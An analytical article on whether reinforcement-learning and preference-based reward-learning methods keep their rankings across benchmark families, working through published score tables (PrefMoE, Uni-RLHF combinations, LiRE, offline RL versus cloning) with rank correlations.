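The original failure is what we would expect under the sceptical view, since MBPO's lead depended on a matter of scale that nobody would list as a feature of the task. The repair is harder to reconcile with that view. If MBPO had won on Gym through a trade-off that suited Gym, adapting it to DMC should have made it worse on Gym, and it didn't. MBPO had a flaw that showed up on DMC but not on Gym, and fixing it didn't require trading performance on one benchmark for performance on the other. This is little help to someone who has to choose a method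 before anybody has found the flaw.

### When the demonstrations come from people

In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations of a task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what the expert did in each state. Small mistakes can then carry the agent into states that the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to copy.

Adversarial imitation learning deals with this by training the agent against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to estimate D, the probability that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. A formula turns D into a reward, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect that reward, and the process repeats. The agent does well when the discriminator can't distinguish its steps from the expert's.

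Researchers have used several formulas for the reward. The three in this table all rise with D, but their signs differ.

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The first formula is always positive, so an agent can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. Suppose a clumsy agent stays upright for 1,000 steps with D at 0.1, and a skilful one falls after 100 steps with D at 0.5. The clumsy agent collects about 105 and the skilful one about 69. The second formula is always negative, so an agent can lose less reward by falling quickly.

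Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested more than 50 such design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, each pairing an environment with a source of demonstrations. They sampled settings at random, dropped options that clearly did badly, and sampled again. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of performance among the runs that used it, which is roughly what someone could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else. An option is therefore unlikely to have lost merely because the other settings were poor.

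In five of the ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops an object. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added a standard correction that lets the agent learn a value for what follows the end of an episode. The reward had done better largely because it encouraged long episodes, which happen to be good in these tasks.

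Their most worrying result concerns the demonstrations. Researchers usually test imitation methods on demonstrations from a trained agent, because these are cheap. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, Orsini and colleagues also had demonstrations from people. Several choices changed in value:

- **Reward formula.** The third formula did best with demonstrations from agents, and the first did best with those from people.
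- **Discriminator input.** Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with agent demonstrations. With human demonstrations it hurt.
- **Regularisation**, which stops the discriminator from memorising its examples. It mattered more with human demonstrations. A technique called spectral normalisation was among the best on every other task, but a different one, PUGAIL, beat it on the two human ones.
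- **Discriminator size and learning rate.** Smaller networks and slower learning worked better with human demonstrations.

Other choices didn't depend on the source. For example, a discriminator with one hidden layer did best on all ten tasks.

Part of the explanation may be specific to these datasets. The human demonstrators stopped when they thought they had finished, but the agent always had to continue for 200 steps, so it often couldn't match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the first reward formula works better here because its underlying measure of mismatch has an upper limit, while the third's does not. They also suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations failed, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

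### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people defend the sceptical view with mathematics, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the version for search. Let X be a finite set of candidate solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm A tries m different candidates, never the same one twice, and Φ is any measure of performance computed from the m scores it finds. Then, for any two algorithms A and B,

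Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

where each sum runs over every possible function f from X to Y, and E is the expected value. If all problems are equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average.

A similar theorem covers learning from labelled examples, if one counts only errors on inputs outside the training data. For yes-or-no labels, every method then averages 50% accuracy across all possible labellings. For example, if a learner is given the labels of three out of four inputs, two labellings remain possible, one with "yes" for the fourth input and one with "no". Any prediction for the fourth input is right under one of them and wrong under the other.

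Wolpert applies this to choosing a method. In his example, Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. Averaged over all possible worlds, a forecaster who predicts that Smith's will keep winning does only as well as one who predicts that Jones's will start to win. So nobody can justify choosing a method by its benchmark rank without assuming something about which problems the world contains.

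But nearly all of the functions in the uniform average are patternless, unlike real problems. A string of random bits has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that real datasets, by contrast, compress a great deal. It also finds that networks designed for images can learn from tables of data on airline delays or advert clicks, which have no spatial structure. Real problems therefore share some structure that one method can exploit. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods beat others on average if simpler problems are more likely.

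Wolpert replies that showing the real distribution of problems isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm suits it. That is correct, but it doesn't support the sceptic. Two methods can tie over all possible problems while one wins on every problem anyone will ever face, because it loses only on patternless functions. The theorem shows that trusting a ranking requires an assumption about real tasks. Only experiments can show whether that assumption holds for a given pair of benchmarks. Some experiments support the sceptic, even in optimisation, one of the fields the theorem covers. *SELECTOR* (2022) reports that statistical comparisons of algorithms on one standard set of test problems were not consistent with comparisons on another.

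### Collapses and reversals

Most of the evidence from the Hopper and the other DMC tasks consists of collapses, in which a method learns nothing. A collapse changes the ranking, but it is fairly easy to catch, because anyone who watches the robot for a minute can see that it isn't hopping and switch to the next method on the list. It is much harder to notice that a working method is worse than another that would also have worked, and this kind of reversal is what would make a benchmark ranking useless as a guide.

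Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide a good example in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They trained six methods on fixed datasets for a simulated robot arm. In the task "Can", the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in "Square" it fits a square nut onto a rod. The machine-generated data came from a reinforcement learning agent at various stages of training, and the human data came from six people of varying skill. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

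| Method | Can, machine data | Can, human data | Square, human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 75.3 | 62.7 | 14.0 |
| BC-RNN | 68.7 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| BC | 64.7 | 86.0 | 52.7 |
| IRIS | 48.0 | 92.7 | 52.7 |
| HBC | 40.7 | 91.3 | 60.7 |
| CQL | 1.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |

BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, drops from first to fifth on the same task when people rather than a machine supply the data, though it still succeeds more than half the time. The squared differences in rank between the first two columns add up to 26, which gives a rho of 1 − (6 × 26)/(6 × 35) = 0.26. Leaving out CQL, which is last in both, lowers rho to −0.30. The machine data contain many poor attempts, but low quality alone probably doesn't explain the change, because when Mandlekar and colleagues used only the demonstrations from their least skilled people, BCQ succeeded 29% of the time and BC-RNN, which copies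 demonstrations using a memory of recent steps, succeeded 92% of the time.

The order can also change a lot within one benchmark family. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave seven imitation methods equal tuning budgets and tested them on four simulated walking and running robots, with five seeds each. Rho between pairs of robots, calculated from their table of final scores, ranges from −0.39 to 0.57 and averages 0.21. With only seven methods, none of these values differs significantly from zero, and some of the scores are very noisy. But behavioural cloning came first on two robots and last on a third, Walker2D. It scored 220 there, while the best method scored 645, and that gap is far larger than the variation between seeds.

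That best method was GMMIL, which rewards the agent for resembling the expert on a fixed measure of similarity, without a trained discriminator. It came first or second on all four robots. So although the full ranking carried over badly, the winner on Hopper or Walker2D would have been a good choice for the other robots too.

Some reinforcement learning methods do well even across the benchmarks where MBPO lost its lead. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MR.Q came first on both of its DMC benchmarks and only slightly behind the leader on Gym. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found that adding the kind of planning TD-MPC2 uses made MR.Q worse on DMC, although it helps TD-MPC2 and the two methods' models are about equally accurate. They traced this to overoptimistic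 value estimates and corrected it by taking the lowest of ten estimates. With one fixed group of settings, the resulting method improved on its rivals across more than 50 tasks from Gym, DMC and a humanoid benchmark. Designers who can see all the benchmarks during development have an advantage that a user with a new task lacks, but these results would be very unlikely if every gain on one benchmark meant a loss on another.

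Mandlekar and colleagues' table also contains evidence against the strict form of the view. The two columns of human data differ in task but not in data source, and rho between them is 0.90, or 0.82 without CQL. Six methods are too few to settle much, but in this case the ranking changed much less when the task changed than when the source of the demonstrations did.

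## The view that features of the task decide which ranking applies

The middle view is that Mandlekar and colleagues' result, in which the source of the data mattered more than the task, is typical. On this view, rankings change because of features that people can measure before training, such as how many preference labels are wrong, how much the annotators disagree, how good the recorded behaviour is and how long the task lasts. A benchmark's family would then be a poor guide to which method will do best. Two locomotion tasks may need different methods because one has noisy labels, while a locomotion task and a manipulation task with equally clean labels may need the same one. Fit, in the score formula given earlier, could then be predicted from these features.

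### Choosing an algorithm by the features of the problem

The idea is older than deep learning. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, described choosing an algorithm in terms of a collection of problems, measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance. The aim is to find a rule S that uses the features f(x) of a problem x to choose an algorithm S(f(x)) that does as well on x as any in the set. The rule saves work only if measuring the features takes less work than trying every algorithm.

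Using a problem's features to choose a method works well for satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. At a 2014 competition, the best of 35 programs solved 77% of 300 problems, and using the best program for each problem would have solved 92%. Automatic selectors can get close to that ideal. Their designers can learn which features favor which program by running every program on many past problems. Reward learning, however, has only a few dozen standard tasks, and each run requires training an agent, so the rule for choosing a method probably has to come from theory.

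Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed one such feature for reinforcement learning. They define it through a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP. Suppose an agent has A possible actions and an episode lasts T steps. At the first step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times and averages the total reward. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then does the same for the second step, and so on. This takes

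T² × A^k × m = T² × A^H steps, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour. With 4 actions, 100 steps, k = 1 and m = 16, H is 1 + 2 = 3 and GORP needs 640,000 steps. If only one sequence of 100 actions earns any reward, H is close to 100 and random exploration has almost no chance of finding that sequence.

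Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan computed H for 155 short tasks without randomness, taken from Atari, the Procgen video games and the MiniGrid mazes, and trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task. Among the tasks that an algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the number of steps predicted from H and the number it needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a GORP-like algorithm that handles randomness solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

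That is a success for measurable features, but H mostly predicts which tasks are hard, and the same tasks are hard for both PPO and DQN. The numbers of steps the two algorithms need correlate at 0.77. H describes the benchmark's ease, the one term in the score formula that doesn't affect the ranking. DQN solved 24 tasks that PPO didn't, and PPO solved 2 that DQN didn't (a calculation from the published totals). Someone choosing between them would want a feature that identifies those 26 tasks. Computing H also requires a complete table of the task's states, sometimes tens of millions of them, which nobody has for a new robot.

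### PrefMoE: one order across families, several within them

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, provide a good test case for reward learning, because they ran four methods on three families and then changed the labels while keeping the tasks fixed. The methods are:

- MR, which scores each step of behaviour separately.
- RIME, which also scores single steps but filters the labels. It ignores labels that its own predictions strongly contradict and temporarily flips the most implausible ones. RIME was designed for agents that keep collecting data, so Yuan, Wang and colleagues adapted it to fixed datasets.
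- PrefMMT, which uses a transformer to read a whole clip, so it can take account of the order of events.
- PrefMoE, their own method. It is PrefMMT with four copies of the final stage, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given clip.

Every method supplied rewards to the same backbone, IQL. Uni-RLHF's 100 crowd workers labeled the locomotion and navigation data, and 10 annotators labeled the manipulation data. The results are family averages over five seeds.

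| Family | MR | RIME | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 tasks) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Navigation (2 tasks) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulation (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

(PrefMoE's six locomotion scores actually average 83.5, which doesn't change its rank.)

Locomotion and navigation give the same order. Manipulation swaps MR and RIME, which lowers tau to 0.67, but the two are only 0.2 points apart and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published spreads, is about 1. So the family averages give no good reason to think the order differs.

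The four methods rank in four different orders across the five individual manipulation tasks. PrefMoE came first and MR last at closing a drawer, while MR came first at closing a window, and tau between the two rankings is −0.33. Much of this disagreement is noise, since all four methods are within 2.6 points of each other on the window task. Noise is a less likely explanation for the result at opening a door, where PrefMMT succeeded 80.8% of the time and PrefMoE 74.7%, a gap of a little over two standard errors.

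### What the experiments tested

Yuan, Wang and colleagues produced a much larger change by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on the six locomotion tasks, on top of any mistakes the crowd had made. PrefMMT lost about 6.8 points for each extra 10% of labels flipped, and RIME only about 2.5. They report that RIME overtook PrefMMT at 20% and led by 59.8 to 57.0 at 30%. A straight line through the average losses would put the crossing nearer 23%, so the two were probably almost level at 20%. PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points per step and stayed in front throughout.

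RIME's final lead of 2.8 points is not very secure, at about 1.7 standard errors if runs vary as much as they did without the extra errors. But PrefMMT had started 10.1 points ahead, and a swing of nearly 13 points is far too large to be chance. Someone with very noisy labels has reason, at least, not to count on PrefMMT's advantage. They could not have predicted the swing just from knowing that the task was locomotion.

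They propose that PrefMMT learns from every wrong label while RIME's filter discards many of them, so the filter becomes more useful as errors become more common. The experiment shows that label errors change the ranking, because nothing else changed, but it doesn't show that the filter is responsible. RIME also uses small networks that process one step at a time, and these may be worse at memorising wrong labels. Running RIME with the filter switched off would separate the two explanations.

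They also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed almost equally well on locomotion, but with 100, PrefMMT did much worse than PrefMoE. They attribute this to people judging by different standards, which a single model has to average but several experts can model separately. This was again a controlled change, although it doesn't show what the experts learned.

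The same result may explain a difference between families. PrefMoE leads PrefMMT by more than 6 points in locomotion and navigation, where 100 people supplied the labels, and by 1.2 points in manipulation, where 10 did. If the number of annotators explains this difference, the smaller lead has little to do with manipulation itself. Family differences should arise this way under the middle view, but this explanation is still a guess because nobody has relabelled the manipulation tasks with more annotators.

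### What they inferred afterwards

The explanations for single tasks are much weaker. Yuan, Wang and colleagues suggest that PrefMoE gains nothing on the door task because all annotators look for the same moment of contact, and that MR wins on the window task because annotators hardly disagree. RIME scored below MR on three of the five manipulation tasks, which they attribute to its filter discarding correctly labelled close comparisons. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers don't report how often annotators disagreed on each task, so the supposed cause is itself inferred from the scores.

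Two of their explanations are for results that their own table contradicts, which suggests that this kind of reasoning is too loosely constrained to be much help in predicting reversals. They write that PrefMMT narrowly beat PrefMoE on the medium-sized AntMaze, and explain that a simple maze gives annotators few routes to disagree about, but the table has PrefMoE winning there by 65.1 to 60.4. They also explain why RIME's filter hurts on most of the locomotion datasets that contain expert behaviour, but in the table RIME is ahead of MR on all three, though by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on two of them.

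Even the error rate, the feature that was tested, does not fully determine which ranking applies. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed which comparisons were wrong. With 30% errors on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, RIME scored 473 when the errors fell at random and 182 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate. On a walking robot, the same kind of error did no harm. They also compared RIME with three methods without a filter, under eight kinds of noise. In 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the walking robot and 56% on a four-legged robot, RIME was not consistently the best.

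In another of their experiments, a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. The agent scored −201, where values nearer zero are better. When the same share of errors was made at random, it scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. So to choose a method, one would need to know not only how many comparisons people get wrong but also which ones, and that is considerably harder to measure in advance.

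### The home advantage

PrefMoE leads all three family averages, but its lead deserves less weight because its inventors, largely the same group that developed PrefMMT, ran the comparison. New methods very often win comparisons run by their inventors. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews methods for training classifiers when one category is rare, and finds that 68 of the 69 studies proposing a method reported it as the best overall. A method that led in one study ranked below the newly proposed method in every later study that included it. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern in methods for choosing which variables a model should use, and reports more mixed results when independent researchers run the comparisons.

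*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* reports that new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced them, but in 64.3% of comparisons by researchers with no stake in either. Newer methods were better on average, but by much less than their inventors reported. This gap can arise without cheating. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* lists subtler causes, including choosing datasets and settings that favour the new method, and tuning it on the same datasets later used to test it.

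A home advantage also inflates rank correlations, much as weak baselines do, because a method that comes first on every benchmark adds only pairs that keep their order. Suppose a paper compares n older methods whose rankings on two benchmarks are unrelated. Adding the paper's own method, first on both, raises the expected tau from 0 to 2/(n + 1), which is 0.5 with three older methods. Leaving PrefMoE out of the table above lowers tau between locomotion and manipulation from 0.67 to 0.33. With three methods left, a single near-tie accounts for the whole drop, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the families agree.

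### Predicting a reversal before running it

The middle view would be much more convincing if its supporters measured a feature and predicted which two methods would swap ranks before running the experiment. For PrefMoE, this could mean having 100 people label the manipulation tasks. If disagreement among labelers drives the result, PrefMoE's lead should grow on tasks where they disagree and stay near zero on the window task.

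Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, come close to such a test. They derived limits on how far each approach can fall short of the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and with total reward never above 1, the limits are

cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

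Here H is the length of the task, S the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. C compares how often the best policy and the dataset take each action in each state. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second, so it is 1 for perfect expert data. With S = 100, H = 100, N = 1,000,000 and C = 1, the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. If C is 1.01 instead, cloning's limit rises to 0.51 and reinforcement learning's stays at 0.11. These limits are guarantees, not predictions of actual performance, but they suggest that a slight mismatch in the data can reverse the order on a long task.

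Experiments in small grid mazes supported this. Behavioral cloning did best on data from the optimal policy, but offline reinforcement learning did much better than cloning when the same policy had supplied the data from different starting positions.

On larger tasks, the ranking also depended on tuning, which a rule based only on the task and its data would leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with the offline method CQL on eleven expert datasets covering mazes, robot arms and a robot hand. By a count from their table, cloning won on nine datasets before they tuned CQL, and CQL won on eight afterwards.

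Computing C also requires knowing the best policy. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers two substitutes that need only the dataset and some reference values: the average reward of the recorded episodes, and the number of different state-action pairs they contain. Cloning competed with the best offline methods when the average reward was high. In reward learning, however, this average can't be computed beforehand because the reward itself has to be learned.

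In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) showed in theory, and then in practice, that the ranking of two ways of training language models on preferences can reverse. RLHF, described earlier, uses a separate reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The researchers proved that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the best policy, and that DPO does at least as well if the language model can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward.

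Shi and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by freezing nearly all of it. Over three seeds, RLHF won when the language model was weakened, and an online version of DPO won when the reward model was weakened. This is the clearest example of a reversal that follows from a stated cause, but they created the weaknesses themselves. Someone with an ordinary reward model doesn't know whether it can represent what people want. If both models fall short, as seems likely in practice, the theory gives no general answer.

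Another approach does not require knowing which features matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) describes fitting a simulator to data already collected in the target environment, running every candidate algorithm in it, and deploying the one that performs best. This replaces the benchmark with a simulation of the target environment, so the choice depends on the simulation's accuracy, and only people who already have data from that environment can use the approach.

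## Locomotion, navigation, manipulation and Atari compared

For control tasks, the most direct evidence comes from studies that ran the same reward-learning methods on more than one benchmark family. Researchers seldom publish rank correlations between families, but their score tables often contain enough data to calculate them. The correlations below were calculated from those tables.

### Twelve combinations on three families

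Yuan and colleagues published the widest table. It includes nine locomotion datasets recorded from three simulated robots, six maze navigation datasets, and nine manipulation datasets in which a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Excluding runs that used the true reward, which would not be available in a real task, the table has twelve combinations of backbone, reward model and label source.

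The simpler reward model is an MLP that scores single steps, as MR does. The other is a transformer, like PrefMMT's, and can give some steps of a clip more weight. The labels came either from the crowd or from a simulated teacher. Each cell below gives the average score over the family's datasets, with the rank in brackets.

| Backbone | Reward model | Labels | Locomotion | Navigation | Manipulation |
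|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | MLP | Simulated | 73.7 (2) | 58.9 (1) | 53.5 (3) |
| IQL | Transformer | Simulated | 69.9 (5) | 57.7 (2) | 55.4 (1) |
| IQL | MLP | Crowd | 73.3 (3) | 55.9 (4) | 49.3 (4) |
| IQL | Transformer | Crowd | 69.1 (6) | 56.1 (3) | 54.1 (2) |
| CQL | MLP | Simulated | 50.9 (11) | 29.3 (8) | 42.4 (5) |
| CQL | Transformer | Simulated | 52.1 (9) | 45.6 (6) | 41.6 (7) |
| CQL | MLP | Crowd | 50.1 (12) | 37.1 (7) | 40.2 (8) |
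| CQL | Transformer | Crowd | 55.7 (8) | 50.1 (5) | 42.2 (6) |
| TD3BC | MLP | Simulated | 74.8 (1) | 28.4 (9) | 2.6 (11) |
| TD3BC | Transformer | Simulated | 63.3 (7) | 21.6 (12) | 5.4 (10) |
| TD3BC | MLP | Crowd | 51.9 (10) | 23.8 (11) | 1.8 (12) |
| TD3BC | Transformer | Crowd | 71.8 (4) | 25.4 (10) | 5.6 (9) |

The squared differences in rank add up to 198 for locomotion and navigation, 232 for locomotion and manipulation, and 28 for navigation and manipulation. With twelve methods the denominator in the formula for rho is 12 × 143 = 1,716, so

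- locomotion and navigation: 1 − (6 × 198)/1,716 = 0.31
- locomotion and manipulation: 1 − (6 × 232)/1,716 = 0.19
- navigation and manipulation: 1 − (6 × 28)/1,716 = 0.90

These figures suggest but do not establish that method rankings on navigation predict rankings on manipulation well, and that rankings on locomotion predict both poorly. Only the 0.90 correlation between navigation and manipulation exceeds 0.59, the significance threshold for twelve methods, and that threshold is too lenient here because the twelve methods are combinations that share three backbones.

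### Most of this is the backbone

In both navigation and manipulation, the four IQL combinations take ranks 1 to 4, the four CQL combinations take 5 to 8, and the four TD3BC combinations take 9 to 12. Two rankings that share these three blocks will correlate strongly whatever the order within them. Rho would still be 0.79 if the order within every block were exactly reversed, and would average 0.90, the observed value, if the order were random. The highest correlation in the table is therefore no evidence that a good way of learning rewards for mazes is also good for robot hands.

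The low correlations also come from the backbone. TD3BC is competitive in locomotion, where its four combinations average 65, compared with 71 for IQL and 52 for CQL. It comes last in the other two families. On the four larger maze datasets, it never scores above 4, even with the true reward, so bad reward learning can't be the main problem. When TD3BC is excluded, leaving eight combinations, rho rises from 0.31 to 0.90 between locomotion and navigation and from 0.19 to 0.74 between locomotion and manipulation.

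To see whether the reward-learning choices themselves carry over, one has to hold the backbone fixed and rank the four variants that remain.

| Backbone | Locomotion and navigation | Locomotion and manipulation | Navigation and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| CQL | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| TD3BC | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With IQL, the best backbone overall, the order of the variants in locomotion is closer to reversed than preserved in manipulation (rho = −0.6). Both MLP variants lead in locomotion, and both transformer variants lead in manipulation. But four variants are too few to show much, since two unrelated rankings of four items have a 5 in 24 chance of producing a rho of −0.6 or lower. The other two backbones each give a rho of +0.4 for the same pair of families.

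The rho of −0.6 for IQL also depends heavily on one of the nine locomotion datasets, a set of recordings from the Hopper robot's training. With crowd labels, the MLP scored 87.1 on that dataset and the transformer 22.7. Without it, the rho is −0.2. The averages in the bottom row are a bit more robust. Navigation and manipulation have by far the highest correlation over all twelve combinations, but their average correlation is close to zero once the backbone is fixed. Still, three sets of four combinations are too little evidence for choosing a method.

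For someone picking a method, the backbone matters much more than these correlations suggest. The best combination in locomotion is TD3BC with an MLP and simulated labels, but it scores 30.5 points below the best combination in navigation and 52.8 points below the best in manipulation. The runner-up in locomotion, the same reward model with IQL, is only 1.1 points behind, a difference well within what a few more seeds might change. It has the top score in navigation and is 1.9 points below the best in manipulation.

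### Reward models and labels

With crowd labels, the advantage of a transformer reward model over an MLP did carry over between families. The transformer won in eight of the nine combinations of backbone and benchmark family. The exception was IQL in locomotion, where that single Hopper dataset decides the result. With labels from the simulated teacher, the transformer won in only four of the nine.

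The split between crowd and simulated labels has a plausible explanation. The simulated teacher adds up the true reward at each step and prefers the clip with the larger total, so a model that scores each step separately has exactly the right form. People may react to one decisive moment instead, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer does well because it can capture such key events. However, the split was noticed only by going through the scores afterwards, so it should be tested on new results before anyone relies on it.

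Whether crowd labels or the simulated teacher's labels do better depends on the backbone. With IQL, the simulated teacher's labels did better in all six combinations of reward model and benchmark family, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. With CQL, crowd labels did better in four of the six, and with TD3BC, in three.

Yuan and colleagues also ran IQL on three simulated driving tasks, where crowd labels were clearly better than simulated ones, with average success rates of 71% and 63%. Most of the gap came from left turns, where the rates were 70% and 52%, with a spread of about 3 points between seeds. The ranking of the two label sources therefore reversed between benchmark families, even though both used IQL.

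The way each benchmark scores agents may explain this result. In locomotion, the benchmark scores an agent by the same reward that the simulated teacher uses, which gives that teacher a built-in advantage. In driving, the teacher computes its labels from a hand-written reward with eight components, but the benchmark counts successful trips. If that reward is a poor proxy for success, the teacher's labels will be poor too.

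The Atari results don't fit this explanation very well, because crowd labels did better on all five games even though the score there also comes from the game itself.

| Game | Simulated labels | Crowd labels | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 | 64.5 | 0.3 |
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 4.9 |
| Enduro | 189.5 | 191.5 | 0.3 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 0.1 |
| Q*bert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 2.3 |

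Three of the five comparisons are effectively ties. The difference on Breakout is convincing even with three seeds, and the difference on Q*bert is suggestive. Five wins out of five would happen by chance 1 time in 32 if the two sources were equally good, or 1 in 16 in a two-sided test.

The evidence on Atari is thin. Yuan and colleagues tested only one backbone there (a version of CQL for discrete actions) and one type of reward model, with 2,000 comparisons per game. With only two label sources to compare, there is no ranking of methods to correlate with one from another family. The results show only that crowd labels tended to do better with CQL on Atari, as they did in four of the six pairings for CQL elsewhere.

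### Seven methods on eight tasks from one family

To tell whether a low correlation between method rankings on locomotion and manipulation comes from the change of benchmark family, we need to know how well rankings correlate within a family. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) provides such a baseline. It compares seven methods on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles everyday objects. Each method learned from a simulated teacher's 500 comparisons of recorded behavior, and each average covers six seeds. The recordings came from agents still learning the task.

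Two of the tasks are pressing a button from above and opening a drawer. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | What distinguishes it | Button | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Scores each step separately | 9.6 (6) | 98.1 (3) |
| PT | Reads the clip with a transformer | 22.9 (3) | 88.7 (5) |
| OPRL | Asks about pairs on which several reward models disagree | 12.1 (5) | 94.1 (4) |
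| DPPO | Trains the policy without a reward model | 3.9 (7) | 35.9 (6) |
| IPL | Also does without a reward model, and learns the value of actions instead | 34.7 (2) | 19.0 (7) |
| SeqRank | Chains comparisons into short ranked lists | 17.6 (4) | 99.5 (1) |
| LiRE | Builds long ranked lists | 67.2 (1) | 99.4 (2) |

The squared differences in rank add up to 50, so rho is 1 − (6 × 50)/(7 × 48) = 0.11. IPL falls from second on one task to last on the other. The rankings agree less than those for locomotion and manipulation in Yuan and colleagues' table, even though the same simulated arm performs both tasks and the same kind of teacher judges them.

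This pair's rho is relatively low. Over all 28 pairs of the eight tasks, rho averages 0.41 and ranges from −0.29 to 0.94. LiRE, Choi and colleagues' own method, raises this average because it came first or tied for first on six of the eight tasks. Among the other six methods, the average falls to 0.21. Most of the remaining agreement comes from SeqRank, which usually did well, and DPPO, which usually did badly. Among the other four methods (MR, PT, OPRL and IPL), the average is −0.12, so their ranking on one task did not help predict their ranking on another.

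Noise accounts for little of this, and the tasks do favour different methods. Choi and colleagues repeated everything with 1,000 comparisons, and the rankings for 500 and 1,000 comparisons on the same task correlate at 0.91 on average. The two sets of runs share recorded behaviour, which may raise that figure a little, but it is still far above 0.41.

Rankings are much harder to predict for single tasks than for family averages, however. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single tasks correlate at 0.41, an average over eight of them should correlate at about 0.85 with an average over eight others like them. With 0.21, the figure for the six older methods, it would be about 0.68. A benchmark with many tasks can therefore rank methods fairly well for the family as a whole but poorly for the particular task that most people have in mind.

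### Why LiRE won, and where it didn't

LiRE changes two things at once, the first being how it collects comparisons. It builds an ordered list of clips by inserting them one at a time. To place a new clip, the judge compares it with the clip in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on until its position is found. Every clip in the finished list has a known order relative to every other, so each judgement yields about eleven training pairs. However, the clips are less varied, because LiRE uses about one new clip for every two judgements, whereas ordinary comparisons use two per judgement.

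LiRE's second change is to drop the exponentials from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of preferring A to B is R(A)/(R(A) + R(B)), with all rewards kept positive. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with the same probability. With exponentials, the rewards for C, B and A could be 0, 2.2 and 4.4. Without them, the rewards would have to be in the ratio 1 to 9 to 81, which spreads the best clips much further apart.

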